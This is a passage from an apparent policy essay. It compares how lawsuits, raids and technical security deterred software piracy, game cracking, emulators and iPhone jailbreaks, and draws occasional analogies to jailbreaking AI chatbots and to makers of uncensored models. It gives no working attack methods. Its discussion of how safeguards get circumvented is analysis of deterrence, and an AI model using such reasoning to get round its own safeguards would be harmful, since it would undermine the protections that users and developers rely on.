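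The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued on the developers' behalf that the program did not break any digital lock. GitHub restored it after 24 days, promised to have experts review similar complaints, and set aside $1 million to help defend developers. The notice therefore left makers of such tools better protected than before.

The protest copies kept the program available for those 24 days, but they would not have kept it working for long, because YouTube changes its site frequently and a downloader that nobody updates soon breaks. Many users later switched to yt-dlp, a version with more active developers, mainly because updates to youtube-dl had become slow. Saved jailbreaks also stop working if nobody updates them.

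### Raids on release groups

In December 2001 police in six countries carried out 70 search warrants against Scene groups in Operation Buccaneer. By October 2002 US courts had convicted 16 people and imposed prison terms of up to 46 months, then the longest US sentences for online copyright piracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operation Buccaneer*. A senior official said in 2003 that the operation had sent a strong deterrent message, but Chandra notes that one group published a new game with the message "We're Back" within five days of the raids.

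A later operation had a much larger measured effect. In August 2020 police raided sites in several countries, and US prosecutors charged three alleged members of SPARKS, a group that released films and television shows. TorrentFreak's *Scene Bust Triggered Historic Drop in Pirate Releases* (2020) reports that the Scene published 1,944 releases on the Wednesday before the raids and 168 a week later. TorrentFreak's follow-up, *‘Pirate’ Releases Recover From Historic Drop Caused By Scene Busts* (2021), gives weekly totals.

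| Week | New releases | Change from before the raids |
|---|---|---|
| Before the raids | 12,776 | |
| First full week after | 3,680 | −71% |
| Second full week after | 4,463 | −65% |
| January 2021 | 11,759 | −8% |

Three people could not have produced most of the Scene's releases, so other people must have stopped. Some were forced to, because police were believed to have taken dozens of the Scene's servers offline. Many other operators closed theirs as a precaution. TorrentFreak's *New Scene Security Notice* (2020) describes a warning circulated by insiders to move and rename servers used by the arrested groups and to avoid any run without the new precautions. The precautionary closures are good evidence of deterrence, but we can't tell from the release totals how much of the decline they caused.

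The raids appear to have reduced the Scene's output before the number of releases recovered. If output rose steadily from mid-September to January, the Scene published over a third fewer releases in those four months than it would have at its earlier rate. Groups may have made up some of the loss by publishing work they had held back. Music releases set a two-week record on the Sunday after the raids, which suggests that music groups were doing this within days.

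Décary-Hétu found in *Police Operations 3.0* (2014) that earlier police operations had not reduced the Scene's output. SPARKS may have had more effect because the raids reached servers that many groups shared. A drop was also easier to detect because TorrentFreak counted releases within days of the raids. A study that compared longer periods could miss most of a drop that faded over a few months.

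### Nintendo and the emulators

On 26 February 2024 Nintendo sued the company behind Yuzu, a free emulator that lets computers run games made for Nintendo's Switch console. A week later the developers agreed to pay $2.4 million and stop work on it. They also closed Citra, their emulator for an older Nintendo console.

Yuzu's developers had published its code, and several people who had copied it soon released versions under new names. That spring GitHub removed 8,535 copies at Nintendo's request. As with the Claude Code forks, this number overstates how many people were working on the code, because most people who fork a project never develop it further. In October 2024 the lead developer of Ryujinx, the other main Switch emulator, shut it down after Nintendo proposed an agreement. The terms are not public, so he may have feared a similar lawsuit, or Nintendo may have offered him something.

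Many of Yuzu's early successors disappeared within months, but developers were still improving others in 2025. There is no reliable count of how many people used Switch emulators before and after the closures. But Nintendo did remove the two most experienced teams, and newcomers needed time to learn those teams' code.

Both teams were easier to deter than Scene crackers. Yuzu's developers had formed a company and collected monthly donations, so Nintendo knew whom to sue and the developers had income to lose. The volunteers who took over the code were anonymous and had no such income. Lawsuits against the makers of uncensored models could likewise drive out the best-known and most professional makers first.

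### The shrinking circle of Denuvo crackers

Denuvo is an Austrian company whose software makes PC games harder to crack. Publishers buy it mainly to delay cracks, since games earn much of their revenue soon after release. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated what that delay is worth. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

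Volckmann's method relied on the unpredictable timing of cracks. heise online's *Games* reports that expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked any sooner than others. This made it fair to compare games that lost their protection early with games that kept it. A crack in the first week cut revenue by about 20% and one after six weeks by about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. After 12 weeks, a crack made almost no difference.

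By these estimates, a game that would have earned $50 million loses $10 million to a crack in the first week but only $2.5 million to one released after six weeks. The true losses could be quite different, because Volckmann had to infer sales from user reviews and player numbers. But a game publisher clearly doesn't need unbreakable protection. An AI company gains less from a six-week delay if the danger is a serious attack, which would do as much harm in the seventh week as in the first.

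For several years the number of people who could crack Denuvo fell. Bulgarian police raided a prominent cracker known as Voksi in 2018, after Denuvo complained. CODEX, one of the most productive groups, retired in 2022. By early 2023 most new Denuvo cracks came from a single cracker, Empress, who then largely stopped.

Fear of the law explains Voksi's departure, but the difficulty of the work is a much better explanation for the general shortage. Scene groups continued to release games that didn't use Denuvo, often on the day they went on sale, even though this was also illegal. If the groups had mainly feared prosecution, they should have stopped cracking both kinds of game.

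The events of 2026 support this. New bypasses, which tricked Denuvo instead of removing it, let pirates play protected games on the day of release, even though the law had not become more lenient. In April HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo* reported that every single-player Denuvo game outside virtual reality could be cracked or bypassed, some within hours. The bypasses required users to turn off Windows security features, so many people preferred conventional cracks by voices38, whom tbreak described as the only cracker still removing Denuvo completely from newer games.

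On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games, without knowing the defendant's name. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, believes this was Denuvo's first lawsuit against a cracker in a US court. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reports from posts on Reddit and X that DenuvOwO, a group that had published bypasses for more than 60 games, disbanded because of the lawsuit within two weeks of its filing.

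After Denuvo sued, voices38 wrote on Reddit that "Everything will continue as normal" and published new cracks in October and November. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Denuvo demanded records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Discord had only a deleted account with no contact details, and Reddit refused to hand over anything. Valve supplied records for seven accounts, but the billing names differed and the data pointed to several countries.

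The lawsuit therefore deterred DenuvOwO's members, whom it did not name, but did not stop the named defendant. They may have thought they were easier to identify, or feared that they were among the ten further unidentified defendants in the complaint. Their departure may not reduce piracy much. Sobiraj reports that another group, RUNE, can now defeat Denuvo too, and cites a forum user who believes DenuvOwO's cracks include the code others would need to continue its work.

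There is not enough evidence to call voices38's persistence defiance. Before the lawsuit, the cracker had already sped up over the summer and released cracks for five Denuvo games on one day in September. There have been some signs of caution since then. The Reddit account named in the complaint is gone, and somebody deleted a linked Steam account on the day the court approved Denuvo's request for records. Like the intruders who saw warnings on decoy computers, voices38 seems to have become more careful but not stopped.

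### Why iPhone jailbreaks became rare

When the iPhone went on sale in 2007, it had no app store, and hackers soon found ways to install their own programs. They called this jailbreaking, a word that chatbot users later borrowed. In July 2010 the US government exempted phone jailbreaking from the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks. The exemption protected people who jailbroke their own phones but not those who distributed the tools.

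Jailbreaking remained popular for several years. In February 2013, people used a new tool, evasi0n, to jailbreak about seven million devices in four days. But by autumn 2025, no public jailbreak existed for any iPhone running iOS 17, which Apple had released two years earlier.

Fear of the law is a poor explanation for the decline of jailbreaking, because the legal risk to users had fallen and the government kept renewing the exemption. Apple did occasionally use copyright law against the community. In December 2019 it had Twitter remove a researcher's post containing an iPhone encryption key, then withdrew the demand. Around the same time, Reddit removed several posts from r/jailbreak after copyright notices, apparently from Apple. The forum stayed open, and jailbreaking had already been declining for years.

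Apple's security improved greatly over the same period. A jailbreak increasingly needed several separate flaws, and Apple fixed them soon after anybody published the jailbreak. Jailbreaks therefore became harder to make and were useful for less time.

Those flaws also became very valuable. In 2015 Zerodium, a company that bought security flaws for resale to governments, offered $1 million for a way to jailbreak an iPhone remotely, and soon announced that a team had earned it. Apple introduced its own bounty in 2016, paying invited researchers up to $200,000. It opened the programme to everybody in 2019 and raised the top reward to $1 million, then to $2 million in 2025. A hobbyist who published a jailbreak for free was giving up a large sum. AI companies' bounty programmes for jailbreaks have paid much less and been harder to join.

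Apple meanwhile reduced demand for jailbreaking by adding features that people had jailbroken their phones to get. It launched the App Store in 2008 and later added quick access to settings, support for other companies' keyboards, and screen recording. Jay Freeman, who ran Cydia, the main store for jailbroken phones, stopped accepting purchases there in 2018 and said the store had been losing money.

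In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in iPhones from the 4S to the X that Apple could not repair with an update. If technical difficulty had been the only reason jailbreaking declined, many owners of those phones should have gone back to it. The flaw did revive interest, but the market for paid add-ons did not recover, which suggests that many people no longer wanted what jailbreaking offered. This evidence is imperfect because the resulting jailbreak stopped working whenever the phone restarted, and users needed a computer to apply it again.

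Spyware companies such as Israel's NSO Group have continued to find ways to break into new iPhones, even though there are no public jailbreaks for them. They sell these methods to governments, which have used them against journalists and activists. Apple can study a public jailbreak on the day it appears, but it may not learn about a private one until somebody finds it on a victim's phone.
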